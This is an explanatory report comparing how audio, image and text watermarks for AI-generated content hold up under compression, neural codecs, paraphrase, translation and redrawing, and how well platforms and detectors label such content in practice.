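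Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *NiMark* that such a mark usually has to be strong, and that a strong mark degrades the picture. Their scheme avoids this problem by computing a verification key from the picture without changing it. In their tests, it held up better than leading alternatives when the picture was photographed on a screen. TIACam also adds nothing to the picture. Both schemes are closer to fingerprints than to watermarks and need a stored record for each picture.

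A publisher could watermark the image of a page of text, so that a screenshot of a chatbot's article would carry a pixel watermark, which it normally lacks. *CoreMark* (2025) tests this approach in Chinese and English. After a screenshot, extraction accuracy stayed above 94% even in small type, while an older method's ranged from 79% to 95% depending on language and type size. This kind of mark survives a screenshot but is lost when someone copies and pastes the text, so it complements a watermark in the wording.

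### Compressed and re-recorded sound

Most audio watermarks survive MP3 compression, which drops detail that listeners are unlikely to notice and keeps the waveform, the curve that describes the sound over time, close to the original. In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026) compressed 600 spoken answers from Moshi, a conversational speech model, eight times in a row at 64 kilobits per second. Of the four watermarks they had added to the finished recordings, AudioSeal, Timbre and CRAW remained detectable in 100% of answers and WavMark in 89%.

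Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and capturing it with a microphone is much harsher on watermarks, though they can in principle survive it. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of nine audio watermarks, reports that all but WavMark and Timbre fell to a bit accuracy of about 0.5, the share of the hidden message that guessing would get right. At distances of 2.5 and 5 metres, most schemes scored below 0.6. Changing the microphone or loudspeaker made little difference. The test used only five samples per scheme, but too many schemes failed for bad luck to explain the result.

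### Why rebuilding does more damage than noise

Neural codecs compress speech much further than MP3. An encoder network turns each short frame of sound into a few tokens, which are entries in a fixed list, and a decoder network builds new sound from them. Moshi's codec, Mimi, uses eight tokens per frame, each from a list of 2,048 entries, at 12.5 frames per second. Each token takes 11 bits, so Mimi uses 8 × 11 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits per second, compared with 64,000 for the MP3 files. One pass through Mimi cut AudioSeal's detection rate from nearly 100% to 0.2%. CRAW, whose designers had trained it against neural codecs, lasted longest of the four watermarks, but four passes removed it.

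Added noise makes a watermark harder to detect but doesn't remove it, so a longer recording can compensate for more noise, just as a longer article can compensate for scattered edits. A codec's decoder reconstructs the sound from tokens alone. If two copies of a sentence, marked with different keys, produce the same tokens, the decoder produces the same sound for both, and a longer recording doesn't help detect the watermark.

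Hiding a mark well makes this outcome more likely. *KeyBound* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers keep a mark inaudible by placing it where louder parts of the speech cover it. Codecs and denoisers discard sound in those same places.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, tested eight systems, including two versions of their own, THRIVE, on both kinds of change. Besides neural codecs, they used vocoders, which build sound from a spectrogram (a chart of how loud each frequency is over time). The table shows their average detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. Its first column covers noise, filtering, echo, resampling, quantization, MP3 and Opus, a codec common in internet calls.

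| Watermark | Distortion and ordinary compression (7 tests) | Neural codecs (5 tests) | Vocoders (7 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 76% | under 1% | under 1% |
| WavMark | 79% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Timbre | 100% | 9% | 98% |
| HFGw | 88% | 3% | 3% |
| RIWF | 45% | 21% | 4% |
| Groot | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| THRIVE on Qwen3-TTS | 100% | 44% | 81% |
| THRIVE on Dots.tts | 100% | 68% | 66% |

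After either kind of rebuilding, detectors found the AudioSeal and WavMark watermarks no more often than they flagged unmarked audio, so a detection was not usable evidence. Timbre's watermark survived vocoders, presumably because the spectrogram they work from keeps far more detail than a handful of tokens.

Some distortions do more damage than the averages suggest. Noise alone cut AudioSeal to 38% and WavMark to 2%. Neural networks don't always erase marks. Two speech-enhancement networks in the same study left AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre fully detectable, probably because the networks clean up the recording they receive instead of reconstructing it from a summary.

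Groot, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, gets much of its apparent lead over THRIVE from hiding a longer message, 100 bits rather than 16. After one codec, Groot's detector read 75% of the bits correctly and recognised 99.7% of clips. After another, THRIVE's detector on Qwen3-TTS read 76% correctly but recognised only 23% of clips. Random guessing would almost never get 75 of 100 bits right, but it would get at least 12 of 16 right about 4% of the time, which is too often for a false positive rate of 1%. Groot is less flexible, though. THRIVE can give each user a different message, while Groot's message is fixed in the trained model, so the provider must retrain the model to change it.

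### Marks designed to survive rebuilding

One remedy is to train the encoder and detector on rebuilt speech. Zhu and colleagues did this for KeyBound and tested it on 300 one-second clips. They detected KeyBound in every clip after a pass through the neural codec EnCodec, Timbre in 1% and WavMark in none. After a conventional, non-generative spectral denoiser processed the clips, they detected KeyBound in all of them, AudioSeal in 17%, Timbre in 1% and WavMark in none.

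Much of this comes from the training. When Zhu and colleagues trained KeyBound without the codec, the share of message bits its detector read correctly after EnCodec fell from 98% to 54%, close to guessing, and detection fell to 92%. Detection carried over to two rebuilding systems that were not used in KeyBound's training. But a network they trained specifically to remove the mark, without access to the detector or the key, cut detection to 2% with no audible damage.

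A detector may still find a mark after the mark's message has become unreadable. After Griffin-Lim, an older method of rebuilding sound from a spectrogram, the detector found KeyBound in every clip but recovered enough of the message to identify the source in only 20%. Liu and colleagues found the same loss when they tested whether THRIVE could identify which of 10,000 users had requested a clip. Its two versions were right 93% and 95% of the time after ordinary processing, but only 39% and 27% after rebuilding. A provider might therefore be able to show that its model made a recording but not which customer requested it.

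Another remedy is to put the mark in the tokens. Speech models such as Moshi generate codec tokens much as language models generate words, so using a key to favour some tokens works for speech too. But the detector has to encode the sound back into tokens, and some tokens change even when nobody has altered the recording. Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Hidden in Plain Tokens* that the expected score shrinks in proportion to r^(h+1), where *r* is the chance that a token comes back unchanged and *h* is the number of earlier tokens that determine the seed. With *h* = 4, this is the *p*⁵ from the text calculation.

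When a token changes, it usually becomes one that sounds similar. Milis and colleagues therefore group the tokens that a codec tends to confuse and favour whole groups, which raises *r*. Lee and colleagues instead assign each token a number, with similar numbers for tokens that often replace each other. After eight passes through Mimi, their watermark, Redwing, was still detectable in 80.7% of Moshi's answers, compared with 8.3% for a standard token watermark. Most of the misses were answers of four seconds or less, which contain too few tokens.

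Token marks are vulnerable to noise and cropping. Milis and colleagues measured evidence as −log₁₀ *p*, where *p* is the calculated probability of getting so high a score by chance, so a score of 2 corresponds to a false positive rate of 1%. Their mark scored 42 on untouched conversational speech, 41 after MP3 and 33 after EnCodec, but only 21 after added noise and 16 after cropping. Noise therefore weakened this token mark more than rebuilding the audio with EnCodec did. The absolute values are unreliable, since Lee and colleagues found that the method flagged almost all unmarked Moshi answers at its nominal 1% level, and its developers confirmed this. The order of the damage is easier to believe, because Redwing behaves similarly. Cropping removes almost all of the Redwing mark by shifting the boundaries between frames, much as cropping a picture shifts the grid under its watermark. Marks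 in the waveform withstand cropping, so Lee and colleagues suggest using both kinds together, though they haven't tested how the two interact.

Watermarks that survive reconstruction often reduce sound quality. On PESQ, a standard measure of how close processed speech sounds to the original (higher is better), KeyBound scores 3.03 and WavMark 4.18. Without the codec in its training, KeyBound scores 3.45. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) describes another watermark that survives reconstruction better than older ones. That watermark scores 3.03, compared with 4.37 for AudioSeal. Redwing does better, reducing quality about as much as the standard token watermark does.

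### When a generator redraws a picture

In *The Orthogonal Vulnerabilities of Generative AI Watermarks*, Yu and Wei (2026) compared two image watermarks, RivaGAN and Tree-Ring. RivaGAN hides a pattern in the pixels of a finished picture. Tree-Ring puts its pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts, so the pattern influences the composition. Yu and Wei counted how often an edit pushed a watermark below their threshold while the content stayed recognisably the same.

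| Edit | RivaGAN lost | Tree-Ring lost |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 22% | 0% |
| Cropping | 23% | 43% |
| Regenerating part of the picture | 67% | 10% |
| Regenerating the whole picture | 67% | 18% |

One would expect this contrast if a generator overwrites fine patterns in the pixels but keeps the composition. The percentages are rough because Yu and Wei scored the two marks on different scales and didn't tie their threshold to a false positive rate. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is also several generations old.

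### Why results differ between papers

A watermark can pass a compression test in one paper and fail a similar one in another. After Opus compression, Liu and colleagues detected AudioSeal in 0.1% of clips and WavMark in 99.7%. Lee and colleagues, who applied Opus eight times at 24 kilobits per second, reported 76% for AudioSeal and 0.7% for WavMark. The recordings, compression settings and scoring methods all differed, so a claim that a watermark "survives Opus" means little without those details.

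Some high detection rates reflect false alarms. Zhu and colleagues detected AudioSeal in 85% of clips after EnCodec, while Liu and colleagues detected it in 0.3%. Lee and colleagues offer a likely explanation. After eight passes through EnCodec, AudioSeal's detector flagged 82% of marked answers but also 75% of unmarked ones, because the codec had raised the scores of both and the detection threshold had been set on clean sound.

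KeyBound has a similar problem with heavy noise, which makes its usual threshold flag 80% of unmarked clips as marked. Zhu and colleagues show that a new threshold, set on equally noisy clips, separates marked from unmarked speech perfectly. But in practice the detector has to use one threshold for every clip, as it does for pictures. KeyBound's second check, which requires the provider's key and 14 correct bits out of 16, protects better against naming the wrong source.

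Developers run most of these comparisons themselves and include their own scheme, and small choices in the setup can favor it. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tests a new watermark against harsher versions of the distortions used in its training, and against codecs that were not used. The competing watermarks work at a lower sampling rate, so their recordings go through two extra conversions, which may weaken those watermarks. These choices are defensible, but an outside group might have made others.

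Gowal and colleagues also allow fewer false alarms than most of the speech studies do, one per thousand unmarked pictures compared with one per hundred unmarked clips. On a platform that checks a million unmarked files a day, the first standard would produce about 1,000 false alarms and the second about 10,000. A speech mark that is detected reliably at a 1% false-alarm rate could be detected much less often at 0.1%.

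## Experiments across media: rewriting, translation, speech and redrawn images

Reading a text aloud and transcribing it should leave a watermark in the wording largely intact. Paraphrase, translation and redrawing do more damage, and how much depends on the watermark and the tool.

### Reading aloud and scanning

Few studies directly measure conversions that preserve wording. In *SSTMark*, a study of speech watermarking, Chu, Chen and Lu (2026) put a watermark into the wording of texts, had a speech synthesizer read them aloud, and transcribed the recordings with the speech-recognition model Whisper. The texts had at most 200 tokens, and the recordings lasted about 40 seconds on average. The detector found the watermark in 91.0% of the transcripts at a false positive rate of 1%, and in 84.7% at a rate of 0.1%. Adding noise as powerful as the voice lowered the 91.0% figure only to 88.3%,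 so Whisper could evidently still make out most of the words.

Transcription errors probably don't account for all of the missing 9%. Chu and colleagues suggest that their watermark needs a fairly long text to work, so some texts may have carried a weak mark even before conversion to speech.

The test conditions also favored the watermark. Synthesized speech has no mumbling or skipped lines, and each word's value in this watermark depends only on itself and the word before it, so a misheard word spoils only two positions. At 95% word accuracy in the transcript, about 90% of the excess hits survive with a two-word window (0.95²), compared with about 77% with a five-token window like SynthID-Text's (0.95⁵).

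A clean scan should do even less damage. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers indirect evidence on messier cases. It tested ten text watermarks against a dozen kinds of alteration at a false positive rate of 1%. Putting everything in lower case, as some speech recognisers do, cut detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 85.6%. Common misspellings cut it to 92.8%. Random wrong letters, which look much like the output of a bad scan, cut it to 32.1%. How far detection falls after a real scan depends on how many words the scan garbles, so the last figure is a warning only about poor scans.

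### Marking speech through its words

For Chu and colleagues, the text watermark was a means of marking speech. Marks in a waveform often fail when a neural codec rebuilds the sound. But a deceptive recording has to stay intelligible, so a mark in the words should last for as long as the recording is of any use. SSTMark works on finished speech:

1. A speech model answers a prompt aloud.
2. Whisper transcribes the answer.
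3. A secret key, the current word and the word before it together determine a value of 0 or 1 for each word. Where the value is 0, the software looks for a synonym that fits the sentence and has the value 1, and swaps it in.
4. A synthesizer speaks the altered transcript in an imitation of the original voice.

To check a recording, the detector transcribes it and counts the 1s. Unmarked speech should have about as many 1s as 0s.

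SSTMark's detection rate averaged 90.0% across compression tests that included two neural codecs, and never fell below 88.9%. After compression with one of those codecs, SoundStream, the waveform watermark AudioSeal was detectable in about 32% of clips and Timbre in 3%. But on untouched recordings, SSTMark was undetected in about one clip in eleven, while AudioSeal and Timbre were detected in every clip. With a different synthesizer, SSTMark's detection rate on untouched clips fell to 85.9%.

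Marking the speech changes some of its words. Chu and colleagues compared the transcripts before and after marking with BLEU-4, a measure of how many runs of up to four words two texts share, which equals 1 when they are identical. The score was 0.59 at the default setting. A stricter rule for synonyms raised it to 0.81 but generally weakens the mark. The texts stayed close in meaning, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a separate measure. That may be good enough for a chatbot's small talk, but a near-synonym is a mistake in a quotation, a legal notice or a dosage instruction, and the listener can't tell that software chose it. Any transcription error Whisper makes in the second step also ends up in the final speech.

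Chu and colleagues then simulated an attacker who queries the detector and alters the waveform until the mark disappears. Against AudioSeal, the attacker succeeded with changes that barely affected the sound, while successful attacks on SSTMark badly degraded the recording. Chu and colleagues tested only alterations to the sound. An attacker could instead reword the transcript and have any synthesizer read the new version, and SSTMark would withstand that only as well as the text watermark inside it.

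### Paraphrase

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran the standard early test in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a paraphrasing model, Dipper, with separate settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder. They tested it on KGW, an early watermark that uses a key to select part of the vocabulary at each position and makes those words more likely. On 300-token passages at a false positive rate of 1%, light rewriting lowered detection from 100% to 97%, and the heaviest lowered it to 57%. By an automatic measure, 94% of the heaviest rewrites were as close to the original in meaning as a typical human paraphrase.

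Liang and colleagues later used Dipper on a wider range of watermarks and translated the texts into French and back. In their main setting, the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote conclusions for academic papers. The table gives detection rates for six of the ten watermarks.

| Watermark | What a word's score depends on, besides the word and the key | Untouched | Moderate paraphrase | French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
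| SynthID-Text | preceding words | 99.8% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| KGW | preceding words | 99.3% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Aaronson–Kirchner | preceding words | 99.6% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| SIR | meaning of the preceding text | 97.8% | 30.0% | 0% |
| RDF | position in the text | 99.9% | 73.8% | 97.8% |
| Unigram | nothing else | 99.3% | 87.7% | 92.1% |

The two watermarks that ignore neighbouring words do best, as expected from the decay calculation. Unigram favours the same list of words throughout, so every favoured word that survives still adds to the score, even if the words around it change. If half the words in the illustrative 400-word text survived at random, Unigram would keep a score of 5, compared with 0.3 for a watermark with a five-token window. But Unigram also makes the model favour the same words in everything it writes, which SynthID-Text avoids by changing its seed.

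SIR's result is surprising because its designers tied the seed to meaning so that rewording would not change it. RDF's result needs some caution because Liang and colleagues write that RDF is more vulnerable to translation than to Dipper, but their figures show the opposite.

Detection levels also vary greatly with the model that wrote the text. Tamim and Khan (2026) point out in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* that, under the same rewriting, detection of KGW was 86% for text from the small model OPT and 33% for text from Llama 3. The ranking of the watermarks is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

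A stronger paraphraser erases most of the differences between watermarks. Liang and colleagues took 100 detected texts for each watermark and asked ChatGPT to paraphrase them at similar length. One round brought detection below 30% for every watermark, and a few more brought it below 15% even for Unigram. They treat this as an extreme case because their study assumes that attackers' models are weaker than the one that wrote the text. That assumption is no longer realistic, since anyone with a chatbot can now make the same request.

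However, a chatbot may add its own mark, as Claude does when it translates, which is why Krishna and colleagues' attacker uses a private model. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, so a Gemini text that Claude has rewritten may lose Google's mark and gain Anthropic's. The right detector, if available, would still correctly show that an AI chose the words, but it would not correctly identify the text's first author.

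Tamim and Khan report the lowest survival rates. They generated 30 texts with each of three watermarks, had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed an automatic check for similar meaning. Among rewrites of texts whose watermark had initially been detected, all 100 for KGW, all 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text lost the watermark.

These results are less decisive than they look. The detectors had caught only nine, five and six of the 30 original texts, so the 41 Unigram rewrites are versions of just five texts. For KGW and Unigram, Tamim and Khan also required a score of 4, a much stricter standard than a 1% false positive rate. Most originals fell short of it, so those that passed probably did so narrowly, and a small drop in score was enough to make their rewrites fail. This may explain why Unigram did so much better in Liang and colleagues'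 tests. SynthID-Text's detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) but only 1 of the 59 paraphrased watermarked ones, so in this setup a positive result on a paraphrased text was no evidence of a watermark.

Newer schemes do somewhat better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains the model Qwen3-14B to apply watermarks described in its prompt. AUROC for three types of watermark was at least 0.993 before any rewriting and between 0.80 and 0.87 after three successive paraphrases. It was between 0.60 and 0.89 after a model summarised the text and then expanded the summary to full length. For two of the three types, a second paraphrase raised AUROC, in one case by 0.065, so differences of that size may well be due to chance. It is also hard to tell from an AUROC of 0.85 how many watermarked texts a detector would catch while rarely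 flagging human writing.

Another approach watermarks the meaning of whole sentences. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) describes one such scheme, SeqMark, and acknowledges that a strong paraphraser could move a sentence into a region of meaning with a different value. In preliminary tests, the paraphrases were often poor text, which the paper interprets as a sign that current paraphrasers aren't strong enough. This defence weakens as paraphrasers improve.

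### Translation

Most translation tests translate text into another language and back, which gives a misleading picture of ordinary use. Someone who translates an English article into Spanish usually wants to publish it in Spanish. In *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for overlooking this. Their three-stage test models a user, possibly unaware of watermarks, who translates English text into Arabic, Chinese or Indonesian, may then edit it, and may or may not translate it back.

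Al Ghanim and colleagues tested four watermarks, including XSIR, an earlier attempt to solve the problem. XSIR groups words that mean the same in different languages and favours or disfavours each group as a whole, so a key that favours "house" also favours "casa". It also derives the seed from the meaning of the preceding text. The researchers find XSIR promising, but conclude that all four watermarks are vulnerable to some form of translation attack. XSIR works only if the translator chooses the matching word, and words rarely correspond one to one across languages.

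The last step of a round trip restores part of the mark, as Al Ghanim and colleagues note about their third stage. The effect can be large. A French text contains hardly any of the English words that Unigram's detector counts, yet in Liang and colleagues' tests the detector found the mark in 92% of cases after translation back into English. The French version must have determined many of the original English words. Academic prose probably strengthens the effect, because a technical term usually has only one good translation in each direction.

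A provider with a suspicious French text could therefore translate it into English and run the detector on the result. Judging by the same figures, this would work well for Unigram but badly for SynthID-Text, which survived in only 23% of the round-trip texts. The provider would also have to guess the original language, and each extra language it tried would add to the chance of a false alarm.

*ChainMark* (2026) measures the loss more finely, using 300 watermarked texts of 200 tokens. Each was translated separately into French, German, Russian and Chinese and back, for 1,200 round trips. According to the theory behind the scheme, if a share δ of the tokens changes, the detection score should keep at least (1 − δ)² of its original value, because the mark depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Changing 29% of the tokens can therefore halve the score. The measured scores were at or above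 the predicted minimum, probably because a translator's changes cluster and leave some phrases whole. Even so, in a variant of the scheme, texts translated into Chinese and back kept only about a quarter of their score.

The instruction-based watermarks lost less detectability after translation into French and back than after three paraphrases, and AUROC for the translated text stayed at 0.93 or above. Translation is meant to stay close to the text, whereas paraphrasing deliberately changes the wording. Translation alters the text more while it remains in the other language, but a round trip can leave more of the original wording than one heavy paraphrase.

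### Pictures described and drawn again

Images can be paraphrased as well as text. An image generator starts from a noisy version of the original and redraws it, guided by a written description of the picture. *Peccavi* (2025), a watermarking method presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, calls this visual paraphrasing and defines it as creating alternative versions of an image that preserve its core meaning. A strength setting between 0 and 1 determines how far the new picture may depart from the original. Near 0 the two are almost identical, and at 1 the generator relies almost entirely on the description.

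In the designers' tests, the average detection score of Tree-Ring fell from 1.00 to 0.68 at a strength of 0.2 and to 0.39 at 0.4. Scores for other watermarks also fell, including several that had scored above 0.9 after compression and added noise. Yu and Wei's regeneration tests also showed declines, but the scores in the designers' tests are hard to interpret. The score is the share of message bits read correctly for some watermarks and a statistical confidence for others. An unmarked picture should average about 0.5 on either measure, yet many of the reported scores are far below that.

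Peccavi puts its watermark in the parts of a picture that are likely to survive redrawing. To find them, the software makes five visual paraphrases of the picture and looks for regions, called non-melting points, that remain prominent in all of them. In a portrait, these would probably include the face. The mark kept scores of 0.82 to 0.86 at a strength of 0.2, although on a different set of pictures from the one used for Tree-Ring. Marking also takes a lot of computation, because every picture needs five extra versions.

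Peccavi accepts that redrawing a picture through visual paraphrasing generates a new image, but argues that a watermark fails at lasting attribution if a generator can reproduce the content without it. It also recognises a limit beyond which the watermark's survival stops mattering because the new picture no longer conveys the original. It is inconsistent about where that limit lies. In one passage, pictures bear little resemblance to the original above a paraphrasing strength of 0.2, while in another the meaning is lost from 0.5 upwards.

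No single number could settle whether a mark survives conversion, because the answer depends on what the mark is for. Suppose someone generates a fake news photograph of a burning embassy and has a second model redraw it. The redrawn picture makes the same false claim, so a platform that relied on the first model's watermark to detect such fakes has lost its warning. If the mark is meant to identify the provider, however, the redrawing counts as a new picture, and the second model's provider should mark it. The label "made with AI" is still true of the redrawing, but the conversion removes the means of checking it unless the second model adds a mark.

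Regenerating an image from a description alone is a bigger change. Yossef and colleagues point out that captions may leave out appearance or composition. A generator that receives only "a burning embassy at night" has to fill in the rest without the original, so no mark in the original's details can reach the new picture.

### Searching the provider's own record

A provider can search its log of past outputs for the closest match to a suspicious text, instead of strengthening the watermark. The software reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Krishna and colleagues proposed this method as a defence against their own paraphraser.

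They tried two kinds of search. One represents each passage as a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and the other, BM25, is a classic search-engine method that compares words and gives more weight to rare ones. BM25 did better. In a log of 9,000 answers from three models, many of them to the same questions, it found 95% of the most heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 75% for the search by meaning.

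A search of 15 million stored passages found 97.3% of paraphrases of passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. The search worked well only on paraphrases at least about 50 tokens long. At 20 tokens, it found fewer than a quarter.

Repeated rewriting also weakens this method. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a finding that five successive paraphrases cut its accuracy by 75%, but adds that nobody knows whether the search failed or the meaning had really changed. Translation would defeat BM25, or any other search for matching words, unless the provider first translated the text back.

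Storing the outputs is the smallest difficulty. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month, which would fit in 5 terabytes. Even a hundred times that would be much smaller than Google's search index, which they put at over 100,000 terabytes. A laptop could search a month's output in about 130 seconds, and a data centre could search it far faster.

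Accuracy at scale is more worrying, because a larger log is more likely to contain something that resembles an innocent text. Growing the log from one million to 15 million passages lowered detection by one percentage point for the book passages but by nearly ten for Wikipedia. If each further fifteenfold increase lowered detection by another ten points, a log of 3.4 billion passages would catch only about 60% of Wikipedia-style paraphrases. This extrapolation is crude, and Krishna and colleagues reasonably reply that longer texts are less likely to coincide, that better search methods exist, and that a teacher could limit the search to the weeks when an essay was due. A test with billions of entries would need a provider's private log.

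Some false matches are unrelated to scale. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, the speech is stored in the log as an AI output. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well, so that a text found in both places counts as memorised. This wouldn't help a student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, because the search will match the student's own work to the almost identical text in the log. Krishna and colleagues say that even the 1% false positive rate in these tests is probably too high for practical use.

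The privacy objection is the most serious, because the log contains everyone's conversations. By submitting guesses, an outsider could learn whether a statement appears in somebody else's chat. Krishna and colleagues propose to answer only yes or no, limit the number of queries, remove private details, and open the service only to trusted users such as teachers. Limiting queries would also hinder anyone rewriting a text until it no longer matches. These measures would reduce the leak, but they would also keep out readers who want to check an article. The log also has to be kept for as long as the texts circulate, which conflicts with users' requests to delete their conversations.

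The method has two limits that no safeguard can remove. Each provider can search only its own log, and a model that people run on their own computers leaves no central log. Krishna and colleagues reply that open models are a problem for watermarks too, since users can generate text without one.

### Which layer each conversion destroys

The text conversions differ mainly in how much of the original wording they keep. The experiments suggest that whether a control survives depends on the size of the piece its detector needs to find intact, which is a finer distinction than whether the control relies on wording or meaning.

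| Conversion | Runs of several words | Single words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud and transcribing, or a clean scan | mostly kept | mostly kept | kept |
| One paraphrase | mostly broken | partly kept | mostly kept |
| Translation, left in the new language | lost | lost, apart from names and numbers | mostly kept |
| Translation and back | mostly broken | partly kept, sometimes largely | mostly kept |

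SynthID-Text detection relies on unbroken runs of five tokens, so a single thorough rewrite can defeat it. The Unigram watermark and BM25 search rely only on single words. A paraphraser can't replace all of these, because changing a name or a technical term would change the text's meaning.

Images lose information in a similar order. Light redrawing overwrites fine patterns in the pixels, stronger redrawing changes the composition, and describing the image in words preserves only the details mentioned.

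## Provenance marks in use since 2025

In a laboratory, the detector receives the marked file directly, but in ordinary use several companies handle the file before a reader sees it. The generator must add a mark, the uploading device and the platform must preserve it, and the platform must look for it and show a label. If any of these steps fails, the reader sees an unlabelled picture, even if the mark could have withstood every edit in Google's benchmark.

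### Labels on social platforms

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported the first audit of AI labels across several platforms. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of images. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings.

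The most recent audit of platform labels is Indicator's second, from March 2026. Indicator posted more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, partly because Google had begun to attach signed metadata more consistently. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used for the upload.

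Some of these failures have nothing to do with conversion. Meta's generator didn't seem to add Content Credentials at all, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. It instead writes an IPTC metadata field for declaring how a picture was made. Instagram recognised some of the pictures with this field, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and IPTC concludes that those three don't examine it. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms do read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

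The audits tested an easy case, in which the person who generated a file also posted it. Reposts are harder, because the first platform may label a file without keeping its metadata. According to Makeinfluence, a marketing site, most large platforms use the metadata to apply a label, then strip the metadata when they recompress the upload. That is a weak source for a technical claim, but OpenAI also lists uploads and downloads among the ways metadata gets lost. Anyone who saves the picture and posts it elsewhere would then be posting it without the label or the metadata.

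A smaller test, described in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), had a worse result. Reporters posted one AI-generated video to eight apps, and only one app told users it wasn't real. One video can't establish a rate, but the result is consistent with Indicator's.

### SynthID spreads beyond Google

A watermark in the pixels remains when an image's metadata is stripped, which is why OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID. OpenAI had attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would also carry SynthID. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July and its provenance work to text in the EU in October.

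Google, which already used SynthID, had meanwhile begun attaching C2PA metadata to images from its Nano Banana Pro generator, as its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes. Talk Android's *It’s official* reports that the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs are also integrating SynthID, and that Google has marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

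Google and OpenAI shared a watermark but at first had separate detectors. In July 2026, someone with a suspicious picture had to use Google's chatbot Gemini to check whether Google had made it, and then OpenAI's website to check whether OpenAI had. Google opened a public detector worldwide on 7 October. It covers media from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia and receives over a million requests a day, according to Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that support for Apple's models is due "soon".

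There is some independent evidence that the watermark survives ordinary sharing. In July 2026, people screenshotted a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell and shared it on several platforms. The watermark was still readable, which exposed the picture as AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Later that month, Ars Technica judged the watermark hard to break but added that it doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation (*Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break*, 2026).

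Successes like the McConnell case are easier to notice than failures, because a tester can recognise a failure only by knowing where the picture came from. Journalists at the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, photographed a screen showing a picture made with Google's AI, and Google's detector found no watermark in the photograph. They also cite a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta, which uses its own watermark, replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal.

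These are single observations, and they don't contradict the detection rates above 99% that Google's engineers measured. Their benchmark consisted of software edits, and photographing a screen is a harsher conversion. But journalists often receive pictures of screens, so a benchmark that leaves them out probably overstates how well SynthID performs in a newsroom.

The strongest challenge to SynthID came in April 2026, when a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered it. The Verge's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (2026) reports that the developer claims to be able to remove the watermark from AI-generated pictures and insert it into others. Google denies the claim. If it is true, the ability to insert the watermark matters more than the ability to remove it, which makes one fake harder to recognise. Someone could insert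 the watermark into a genuine photograph to discredit it, and the more people trusted the detector, the more convincing the accusation would be.

### When the detector gives the wrong answer

Several of the reported errors came from the software around the watermark. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini about an image the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the image contained markers of Google's AI tools. In the third test, it answered that Google's AI had not made the image.

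In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) traced a similar contradiction to its cause. The fact-checking site Lead Stories took one real and one AI-generated photograph, plus a short video of each kind, and uploaded them in pairs to four separate chats. In all four, Gemini gave the second file the result that belonged to the first, so it reported a real picture as watermarked after an AI-generated one and an AI-generated picture as unwatermarked after a real one. Anyone who checked two such files in one chat could get this wrong result however reliable the watermark itself was. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

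A later case is harder to explain. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that politicians had shared five images that Google's detector flagged as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. The main evidence that the images were real is the posters' word, and someone can use an AI feature in a photo app without thinking of the result as an AI image. Still, Google updated the detector afterwards, which suggests that the detector was at least partly at fault.

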